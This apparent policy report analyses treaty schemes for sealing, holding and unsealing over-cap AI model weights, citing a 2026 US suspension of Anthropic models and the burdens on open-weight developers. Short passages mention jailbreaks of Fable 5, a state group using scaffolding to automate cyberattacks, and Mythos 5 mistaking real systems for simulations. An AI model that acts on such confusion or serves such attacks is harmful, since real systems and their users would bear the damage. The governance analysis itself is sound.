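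To take weights from a company, a government would need a different legal basis from export control. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use in return for payment, to bring chips into monitored facilities. The same power might extend to weights, though a court would have to set a price for a model that nobody may legally replace.

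### Destruction instead of custody

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would create a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier systems throughout their existence. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

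Destroying a model has a clear advantage over every form of custody, because a later government can't abuse the model and a country that leaves an agreement can't get the model back.

The bill classifies models by their capabilities rather than by the compute used to train them. One of its definitions covers any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read broadly, that definition may include some of the strongest models of 2026. Other models above the compute cap could presumably stay in use once their developers had removed the dangerous capabilities. But developers can't reliably remove a capability from a finished model, so the agency might have to choose between destroying a useful model and tolerating a dangerous one.

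The agency also could not supervise destruction outside US jurisdiction. If China kept comparable models, the United States would have given up a means of defence and removed only part of the danger. Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements, but a domestic ban could take effect long before one was reached.

### Rivals who each hold a key

If the United States and China each held one of the two keys needed to open a sealed model, neither could use that copy without the other's consent. Neither would then have to trust the other's promises about its military use. No other arrangement deals as well with the difficulty each country has in believing the other.

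Stopping the model is harder once it is running, because the country that hosts the chips could expel the other's staff and carry on. Scher and colleagues describe a possible remedy, though they left it out of their draft. Both countries could install killswitches in large clusters, so that either could permanently shut off the other's. But a killswitch would be a tempting target for hackers or hostile governments, who could use it to disable a country's data centers in a crisis. They also mention putting key infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew.

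The number of keys determines who gains if a state withdraws. If there are two keys and both are necessary, a state that leaves can keep the model sealed forever but can't use it. If there are three and any two are enough, the remaining state and a neutral holder can open the model without the state that left. This discourages withdrawal, but it also lets the neutral holder give the model to either side, so both rivals would put pressure on the holder.

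Other countries would have no say. They would depend on two governments to keep the models sealed, and those two governments could agree to use the models against everyone else.

### An international technical body

The organisation in the draft by Scher and colleagues is more an inspectorate than a custodian of models. Its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, appoints the director-general for four years, renewable once, and its members fund the budget. In an emergency the director-general can change the compute thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

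The vetoes reassure each power that the organisation won't be turned against it. They would probably also let the United States or China block a finding that it had broken the rules, the weakness that Baruch wanted to remove from his atomic plan. The other power could then respond on its own, since the draft lets members take protective action, including military action as a last resort.

The technical body can request checkpoints, including the final model, from training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Tests on these models help the body decide whether the thresholds are still low enough. A nearly identical clause appears in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

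These requests mostly concern models below the cap. But under the draft by Scher and colleagues they also cover fine-tuning, so a developer that gave an over-cap model more than 10^22 FLOP of further training might have to hand over the result. The technical body would then hold an extra copy of an over-cap model. The draft requires "robust security practices" of the body, which is too vague for the custodian of a model like Mythos 5. The draft also allows tests in monitored data centers, and the body could reduce the risk of theft by testing over-cap models at the developer's site.

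The two drafts differ on who decides and who gets the information:

| | Scher and colleagues | The *If Anyone Builds It* draft |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a run above 10^22 FLOP | Written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors | The authority's approval, or 30 days' silence unless it asks for more time |
| Information about permitted runs | Goes to both governments | Stays with the authority unless it finds a violation |
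| Exemptions from the cap | Either power can veto them | Two thirds of the Executive Council must agree |

A two-thirds vote on exemptions would require both members of a two-member council but only ten members of a 15-member council, where neither the United States nor China could block an exemption alone. Smaller countries would probably prefer voting, but the United States and China seem unlikely to join without a veto.

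Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, a member state may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year it must move its large chip clusters to a place outside the country that the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable, so that it can't train or deploy models above the thresholds. Even after leaving, it could face military action if there were credible evidence that it was working toward superintelligence. These terms go beyond any the drafters readily found in earlier treaties. The drafters acknowledge that withdrawal is hard to prevent in practice, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to continue its weapons programme despite sanctions.

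The withdrawal article doesn't explicitly require a departing state to give up any weights, and a cluster of 16 chips, too small to count as large, can run many over-cap models. The article also doesn't suspend a departing Council member's vote, so the United States or China could object to every place proposed for its own chips. But few states would sign a treaty that gave them no right to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which surveys existing agreements, also recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances.

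### A single multinational laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. Member states would ban training outside the laboratory above a threshold, with 10^24 FLOP as the suggested figure. *Taking control* (2023) combines the laboratory with a global compute cap and also makes the laboratory responsible for preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally.

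The laboratory would first experiment with the largest existing models, and would presumably need their weights to do so. It would then try to build models that are equally capable and provably safe. If that succeeded, it would slowly move on to stronger models, stopping whenever it couldn't show that they were safe.

Its computers would have no internet connection, and its scientists would undergo strict background checks and work in separate groups. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the US military kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret although about 130,000 people worked on it. The project is a poor precedent, since Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed on the design of the bomb.

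The laboratory is appealing because it would have no competitors and so could wait without falling behind. Countries without an AI industry would get some influence over the technology and a share of the benefits, such as medical discoveries, which cost little to share. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield makes a related case for a joint project led by the United States and its allies, arguing that it could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than one run by a company or a single state. China would probably still see it as an American project, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase.

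Some countries may not want to depend on American custody. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. It urges a group of "bridge powers" to build frontier models together to protect their sovereignty. A compute cap would forbid this plan unless the group got an exemption.

Even people who want a cap disagree about whether to exempt a multinational laboratory. Miotti later helped to draft a cap treaty that doesn't mention the laboratory, and *A few comments on the proposed treaty*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the treaty should continue to leave it out. In the commenter's view, countries will want to exceed the cap for their own projects if it is low enough that doing so is clearly safe, but if it is high enough that nobody can be sure, exceeding it isn't safe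 for an international laboratory either. The commenter also thinks people can accept a rule without exceptions, but not one that lets "the more responsible group" do something dangerous.

This argument is convincing against letting the laboratory train larger models, but weaker against giving it custody of existing ones, because developers have already run those and know more about how they behave. A treaty could give the laboratory over-cap models for safety research and still hold it to the same training cap as everyone else.

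Hausenloy and colleagues propose no voting rules for the laboratory and no procedure for withdrawal. They suggest a neutral site in a country like Singapore, but the host could seize the laboratory in a dispute. Under the November 2026 rule, American exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore unless the recipient is a qualifying company whose headquarters or parent is in the United States. The US government could therefore cut off the laboratory's chip supply without formally withdrawing. A network of fewer than ten laboratories, which Hausenloy and colleagues mention as an alternative, would limit what any one host could seize but give thieves more targets.

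### Custody without the power to run a model

Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries to join the ban but few people to do the most advanced research. The laboratory would vet its results before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. Most members would have to trust a small group whose work they couldn't see, and that group would control the world's most capable models.

Scher and colleagues face a similar objection, and concede that an authoritarian government could misuse an agreement to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers. They reply that the current race is more dangerous, because whoever built an aligned superintelligence might gain unrivalled economic and military power. That is a fair defence of a cap, but it doesn't settle who should hold the models that already exist. Several competing companies have them now, and moving them all to one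 organisation would concentrate power further.

The danger of abuse depends largely on whether the custodian can run the models it holds. A government or laboratory with the weights, chips and experts in one place can start a model on the decision of a few people, for repression or war as easily as for research. A custodian with only encrypted files and one share of a key cannot do this alone, but it would also be slow to help in an emergency, when defenders might need the model within hours.

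For models that nobody should run for now, the best choice seems to be to divide the keys among rivals and have an international body check the seals. For models that stay in use, inspecting the developer is probably better than moving the weights to a new custodian. Moving them would add a copy and an operator, and it would not prove that the developer had deleted its own copy.

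## Conditions and procedure for unsealing a model

The holders of a divided key need to know when to use it. No treaty body has yet decided when to unseal a model, but the US government made a similar decision in June 2026, when it suspended two frontier models and restored them within three weeks. This is the only full cycle of suspension and return so far. Because Anthropic kept the weights throughout, the case is evidence of how governments decide but doesn't show how escrow works.

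### The order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, access to either model. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

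The models came back in stages:

| From | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | None | US organisations on a government list |
| 1 July | The public, with a new classifier | The listed organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

The trigger was the Amazon report on Fable 5's safeguards. In one case in the report, the model found a software flaw and wrote code showing how to exploit it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's version from David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who said that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replies that every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the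 same demonstration.

Anthropic's version of the Amazon report seems closer to the truth. The company says the government's own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But officials may have had other reasons to worry. Days before the order, the head of red-teaming at the UK's AISI reported "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5, according to The Stack.

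### Whether API access is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect at once. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert cited by the Miami Herald said that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. This second ground is a strange basis for the order, because the order also covered British and Canadian users.

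Both grounds require an export, and letting someone query a model is probably not one, since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the Bureau lacked the power to control such access.

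Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives a counterexample to the argument that API access is an export because customers can extract a model's technology by distilling it. An engineer can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations don't count giving that version to a foreign national in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein also raises the theory that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed for a cyberweapon. That might justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all access only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was in dispute.

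The order probably exceeded the department's powers, but no court ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, reports that the company dropped the suit after access returned.

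Even a plaintiff who wants to continue may not get a ruling. The D.C. Circuit (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed an earlier case about export licences as moot after the State Department stopped refusing them. A government can therefore suspend a model, lift the order before judgment and leave its powers as uncertain as before. The Bureau's November 2026 rule on chips doesn't seem to clarify those powers either, and Morrison Foerster notes that it removed the export classification for model weights. A country that joined a treaty would need a law that explicitly covers access to a model, or its courts might not uphold a seal.

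### What the secrecy cost

Anthropic had to work out the government's objection from spoken explanations, and outsiders knew even less. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria the department would use to restore access, how long this would take and who would decide. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* observes that the government's silence led some people to suspect that it was singling out Anthropic, with which it was already in a legal dispute. S&P Global (2026) reports that the Bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that the order was based on a risk evaluation but had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

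The order's breadth caused other harm. AISI lost access to both models while testing them. The European Union lost its newly offered access to Mythos within days, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. More than a hundred technology executives complained that the government had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

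The decision to lift the restrictions was almost as opaque. If CAISI already thought highly of the old safeguards, its tests of the new classifier don't by themselves explain why officials changed their minds. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded them, so another developer in the same position would not know what to fix.

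Anthropic also agreed to terms that went beyond the flaw. It would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models, according to Lutnick's letter of 30 June, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. The company may have wanted to do this anyway, but a developer whose best product is offline cannot easily refuse. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, described the administration's approach as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

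There is a good reason to keep a jailbreak secret until the developer has fixed it, because publishing it would help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to the standard the model must meet, the name of the decision-maker or the deadline.

### Finke's four criteria

Finke asks when states that have capped training compute should raise the cap, and proposes four criteria for judging the conditions for doing so. Accuracy means the condition is met only when the danger has fallen, even if companies try to meet it without reducing the danger. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether the condition has been met. Preservation of sovereignty means a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes. Precedent means similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

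Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments take AI as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic benefits from it. Finke's ratings for three kinds of condition are:

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
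| Progress in preparedness, as judged by experts or shown by tests | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

Finke recommends combining them in a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

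These ratings change when the decision is whether to unseal one model. Testers can examine a sealed model directly, whereas any safety test for raising a cap involves guessing about models that nobody has trained yet. Unsealing is also easier to reverse, provided that the model runs only on guarded machines, because nobody can untrain a model built under a higher cap. But the politics are harder. Many states gain when a cap rises, because it burdens every state that wants to train large models, whereas a seal mainly burdens the owner and its home country, and rivals may be happy to leave it in place.

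A fixed date is a poor condition for unsealing a single model, because time passing doesn't make the model safe. Finke notes that developers could spend the last years of a cap preparing for a rush of training, but a date for unsealing a model avoids this problem because nobody can train a model that is locked away. But states can postpone a date indefinitely, as they did with the destruction of the smallpox stocks. A date is more useful as a deadline for a review, with the model staying sealed unless the reviewers decide otherwise.

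How much experts agree depends on the question they are asked. Finke considers asking a council for the probability of catastrophe over, say, 25 years, and expects governments to disagree with its answer or with the weight it gives to different harms. For a single model, the council could judge the much narrower question of whether a named group, using the model behind specified safeguards, could do substantially more harm than it could with models already available. Experts will still disagree, but testers can collect evidence on this question within months.

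A safety demonstration is the most accurate of these conditions because it tests the model itself, but its results can still mislead. Finke describes a trial of Anthropic's classifiers in which testers spent about 3,000 hours without getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A test by a limited group can justify a limited release, but not immediate access for everyone.

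Storing finished models affects the rules for emergency withdrawal most. Finke bases the four months' notice on the time it took to build the fastest large data center, because a state that leaves a compute cap still has to train a model. A state that recovers a finished model, however, can run it the same day. Four months is also far too long to wait if the emergency is a cyberattack. The better solution is to release the model briefly to defenders whom the parties have approved in advance and then return it to storage, so that no state has to leave the treaty to get help.

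Precedent gives little guidance on unsealing. None of the treaties in Finke's survey sets specific conditions for ending the treaty entirely, and most of their exit clauses deal with a state that wants to leave. The IAEA fuel bank is a closer precedent, because the IAEA settled the conditions of sale before anyone asked for uranium.

### A procedure in six steps

The parties should agree on the following procedure when they seal a model, before anyone knows who will want it back.

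1. The owner, a member government or a group of defenders files a request. It states who would use the model, for what, on how many chips and for how long, and what has changed since the sealing. The custodian publishes everything that wouldn't help an attacker and must reach a decision within a set time, perhaps 90 days. After a refusal, the applicant waits a year unless there is new evidence, because every opening exposes the weights to theft.
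2. The key holders decrypt a copy inside the guarded site, on machines with no physical connection to any outside network. Inspectors check this themselves. In the hacking exercises of 2026, the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access when it did.
3. Two or more teams, including one from a rival country, test the model separately and submit their findings before seeing each other's. They could start with the four areas in which Dario Amodei has called for mandatory outside testing, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. They test the model with its safeguards, as a customer would meet it, and without them, as a thief would. The custodian then encrypts it again under a new key.
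4. The members vote on whether the results meet the criteria fixed at the sealing, and publish their reasons. The owner can answer the findings but has no vote.
5. If the vote succeeds, the model runs at the guarded site and users receive only its answers. A small group of defenders goes first, with a limit on inference. More users follow only after a minimum period and a review of the logs.
6. The custodian can reseal the model at any stage. A severe jailbreak, a theft attempt or harmful behaviour by the model would trigger an immediate suspension, and a vote would follow on whether to make it permanent.

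The June case supports some of these details. The government chose a few organisations to use Mythos 5 first, but Fable 5 returned to the whole public just five days later, too soon to learn much. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* asks who sets such tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse excluded people have. It contrasts the published legal powers of the EU's AI Office with a US order of 2 June that sets a classified threshold for early government access to new models. An applicant left off the list for an unsealed model should at least be able to appeal to someone who didn't draw it up.

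Lutnick also kept the power to reseal the model. In the letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change" and to alter the list of users at any time. A government needs some such power, but this wording would let it withdraw a model for any reason. It would be better to tie withdrawal to an agreed severity scale for jailbreaks.

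Resealing works only while the weights remain in custody. If the owner wants to move them back to its ordinary servers, the members should treat this as a separate request and require a higher standard of security, because the unsealing could not be reversed if the weights were stolen from those servers.

### Why an old model needs new tests

A model that passed every test in 2026 could be considerably more dangerous in 2031, because people can find new ways to use its weights even though the weights don't change in storage.

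More inference is one reason. Suppose that the cost of running a given model halves every year. After five years the same budget buys

2^5 = 32

times as many tokens. By the 2023 estimate that Ord relies on, 32 times more inference is worth roughly 5 to 32 times more training. If the gains didn't level off first, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with at least 5 × 10^25. The testers therefore need a much larger inference budget than the one used at the sealing.

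Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, can also make a moderately capable model useful for attacks. RUSI cites a case from late 2025, reported by Anthropic, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used custom scaffolding and a model anyone could buy to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Testers should use the best scaffolding available at the time of the request and let outside experts try to improve it.

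The safeguards also become outdated, because classifiers sealed with the model were not trained on jailbreaks invented since. The provider may have to retrain them before the tests begin. The model may also respond badly to changes in the world since it was sealed. Mythos 5 mistook real systems for simulations, and unfamiliar dates and software might make an old model more likely to do the same.

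New tests can also justify release. Defenders may have fixed the flaws that the model was good at finding, or open-weight models may have caught up with it. In that case, the seal gives little protection and mainly harms the owner. Testers should compare the model with those available on the day of the test, not those available when it was sealed.

### How many members must agree

Any voting rule can make two mistakes, releasing a dangerous model or keeping a safe one sealed. Suppose that five members vote, and that each judges the model correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. If the model is dangerous, each member wrongly votes for release with a probability of 0.2. Under simple majority, the chance that at least three do so is

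10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8 percent.

Under unanimity, the probability of unsealing an unsafe model is only 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. But a safe model then needs five correct votes, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so it stays sealed 67 percent of the time. The last column of the table shows the results if one member always refuses, perhaps because it gains from a rival's loss.

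| Votes needed for release | Dangerous model released | Safe model stays sealed | Safe model stays sealed if one member always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.03% | 67% | 100% |
| Any four | 0.7% | 26% | 59% |
| Any three | 5.8% | 5.8% | 18% |
| Any three, including one member with a veto | 3.6% | 22% | 28%, or 100% if the veto holder refuses |
| Any three, including two members with vetoes | 2.0% | 37% | 39%, or 100% if a veto holder refuses |

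Honest mistakes by cautious members matter less when requests to unseal a model can be repeated. If the members reconsidered from scratch every year, a safe model would have a 98 percent chance of winning a unanimous vote at least once in ten years, while a dangerous one would have a 0.3 percent chance. Under majority rule, the dangerous model's chance would be 45 percent. Permanent deadlock therefore comes mainly from a member that will not change its vote whatever the evidence, and under unanimity or a veto, new tests cannot end it.

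The figures understate the risk of mistakes. If all five members rely on one flawed report, they may all be wrong, and requiring unanimity is then hardly safer than relying on a single vote. This is the main reason to have separate testing teams. Members also remember how they voted last year, so later votes are less independent than the calculation assumes.

If everyone votes honestly, requiring any four votes makes both kinds of mistake less likely than giving two members vetoes does. The United States and China would probably insist on vetoes anyway. Finke suggests that parties could name a subset of signatories whose agreement is enough to move to the next phase, but both countries would presumably want to be in that subset.

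Members who can veto opening the model need not be able to veto closing it. If any one of the five members could order a temporary suspension, and each recognised a dangerous model 80 percent of the time, at least one would act in 99.97 percent of cases. However, there would also be a 67 percent chance that at least one member suspends a safe model by mistake. A suspension ordered by one member should therefore lapse after 30 days unless a majority extends it. That member should have to publish its reasons and present new evidence before ordering another suspension.

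## Unequal burdens on open-weight developers and on countries

Seals, votes and suspensions work only if the owner still controls the weights. Moonshot could switch off its own Kimi K3 service at a treaty body's request, but everyone who had downloaded the model could keep using it. The same treaty would therefore burden some developers much more than others. Because most leading open models are Chinese and most leading closed ones are American, it would also burden some countries more than others.

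### Open models above the cap

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), an October lecture at Harvard, lists Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai) as examples of developers that publish weights. Amazon joined them on 1 December with Ergo, which has 55 billion active parameters. By the usual formula, Ergo would pass the strictest proposed cap, 10^24 FLOP, after about 3 trillion training tokens, so it is almost certainly over that cap.

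*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time from when a closed model on public sale first scored as well to when the open model's weights were released.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta (US) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | About 4 × 10^24, including V3 | 130 |
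| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | Very probably above 10^25 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | Probably above 10^25, if built on K3 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | Almost certainly above 10^24 | 175 |

By 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Ergo was 177 days behind. The true gaps may be longer, since companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

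The gap also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap at four months across many tests since January 2026, but at six to seven months in cybersecurity, where Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open model in October. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two slightly older models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private figures are probably more accurate.

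### What the same rule costs each developer

Under an API-only rule, a closed provider can carry on its business as before, apart from the cost of meeting any new safeguard standards, while a developer that publishes weights has to give up its way of reaching customers.

| Who pays | API-only rule | Order to seal the model |
|---|---|---|
| A closed provider, such as Anthropic | Keeps its business | Loses the product |
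| An open developer with its own API, such as Moonshot | Keeps the API but can't publish new over-cap weights | Loses the API, while downloaded copies keep running |
| A public or academic developer with no API | Must find a host or stop offering new models | Loses little income, but also its control over later versions |
| A company running downloaded weights | Keeps old versions and gets no new ones | Keeps its copy |

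The last column shows that the burden can also fall more heavily on closed providers. A closed provider has the most to lose from an order to seal its model, because its customers have no copies to fall back on. When the US government's June order took Claude Fable 5 offline, people running open models were unaffected. Open developers would reasonably object to an API-only treaty, and closed developers to escrow.

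Moonshot seems well placed to adapt because it already sells access to its models. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale on 23 October, 12 days before the weights came out. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the price as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Some open developers are moving toward paid use anyway. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

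But publishing weights also lets customers supply the chips that run the model. Under an API-only rule, Moonshot would have to process every request on machines it owned or rented, or license the weights to approved hosts. American export rules limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent. Anthropic faces no such limit, so an API-only rule would burden a Chinese developer more than an American one even if it didn't mention China.

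Public developers have a different problem. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. The larger version of this model, Apertus, has 70 billion parameters and saw 15 trillion tokens in training:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training Apertus took six times the compute that the strictest cap allows, though the model is far weaker than the strongest models of 2026. Switzerland could keep the copy it has already published but couldn't train a successor of the same size. If the rule also covered new versions of old models, the consortium would have to run a commercial-grade service to offer an update.

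### American companies that use Chinese models

The House report shows that some of the burden would fall on users in the United States, the country with the strongest closed models. Its Republican chairmen found that American businesses, from startups to Fortune 500 companies, increasingly use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also found that much of this use is hard to track.

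According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. So if Alibaba stopped publishing weights, it would lose no direct income from Airbnb, but Airbnb would have to find another supplier for later versions.

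The price of tokens would probably be a small part of the cost. Suppose each interaction involves 5,000 tokens read and 500 written. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices, 80,000 of them would cost

(400 × $2) + (40 × $10) = $1,200 a day,

or about $440,000 a year. Opus 5.5 would cost twice that, which is still trivial for a company with revenue above $10 billion. The larger costs are the months of work that the chairmen say replacing a model can take, and the loss of control over customers' data and over when the model changes. A startup that runs a coding agent all day would feel the price much more.

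The chairmen compare the situation to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Their recommendations include building American open-weight models and barring Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairmen also argue that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distilling American models. How much is hard to measure, but even if the chairmen are right, a company like Airbnb would pay the same to switch.

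### The United States and China

An API-only rule suits the United States better than any other country because its companies sell the leading closed models. The rule would stop the Chinese open-weight releases that worry the chairmen, but also the American alternative they want. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) recounts that in March the Commerce Department invited companies to propose complete packages of American AI technology for export. The US government would have to decide whether it wants foreigners to hold American weights or only use the models through an API.

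China's interests are the opposite, but its government is less committed to open release than its companies' record suggests. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that by early July officials had met leading companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts proposed barring the most sensitive models from public release or restricting them to domestic use.

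The policy that followed was milder. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and required exporters to register such transfers immediately (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Technology already in the public domain is exempt. A ministry spokesperson promised nearly automatic licences for releasing AI technology as open source, in answers to journalists carried by ifeng (*商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week.

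*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that China's draft doesn't cover use through APIs, websites or apps, even when the underlying model is on the list. The American order of June, by contrast, treated giving access to a model as an export, a claim Mayer Brown calls novel. China's draft already distinguishes access to a model from transfer of the model itself, as an API-only treaty would need to. China would still have good reason to refuse such a treaty if its developers had to give up open release while American chip controls kept them from serving customers at home and abroad.

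Chinese officials also worry that the United States might use Claude Mythos against China. An API-only rule would not reduce that risk, because the US government could still get the model from an American company.

### Europe and states without frontier developers

The European Union has large markets and detailed rules but few frontier models. Its best-known developer, France's Mistral, has published the weights of many of its models. The EU AI Act exempts openly licensed models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, so open release already doesn't excuse the strongest models from oversight. But the EU would resist a treaty that left American APIs as its only source of such models.

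After the June order, public access to Fable 5 returned in under three weeks, but a week later Reuters reported that Mythos was still available only to some American organisations. The EU had lost access to Mythos within days of getting it, and no foreign customer had a say in when access would return. Contracts with the provider did not protect these customers, because the provider had to comply with the order.

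This order came without public criteria or a promised end date. One short interruption doesn't show that foreign access to American models will usually be unreliable, but governments judge suppliers partly by what those suppliers are able to do in a crisis. A European bank that had built its security work around Mythos would have had to find another tool immediately. If it had used a model with downloaded weights, it would have needed its own chips and staff, but no foreign government could have switched the model off.

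States without a frontier developer would depend even more on others, though an over-cap rule would not affect much of their current AI use. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds Māori speech models, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs offline on a phone. Models that small are far below any proposed cap. The rule would matter to a ministry or university that wanted a strong general model under its own control, particularly where internet connections are poor or the law forbids sending records abroad.

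Using open Chinese models also creates a form of dependence. The House chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Beijing could stop future releases, and its officials have already discussed doing so, but users would keep the versions they had.

### The objection from fairness

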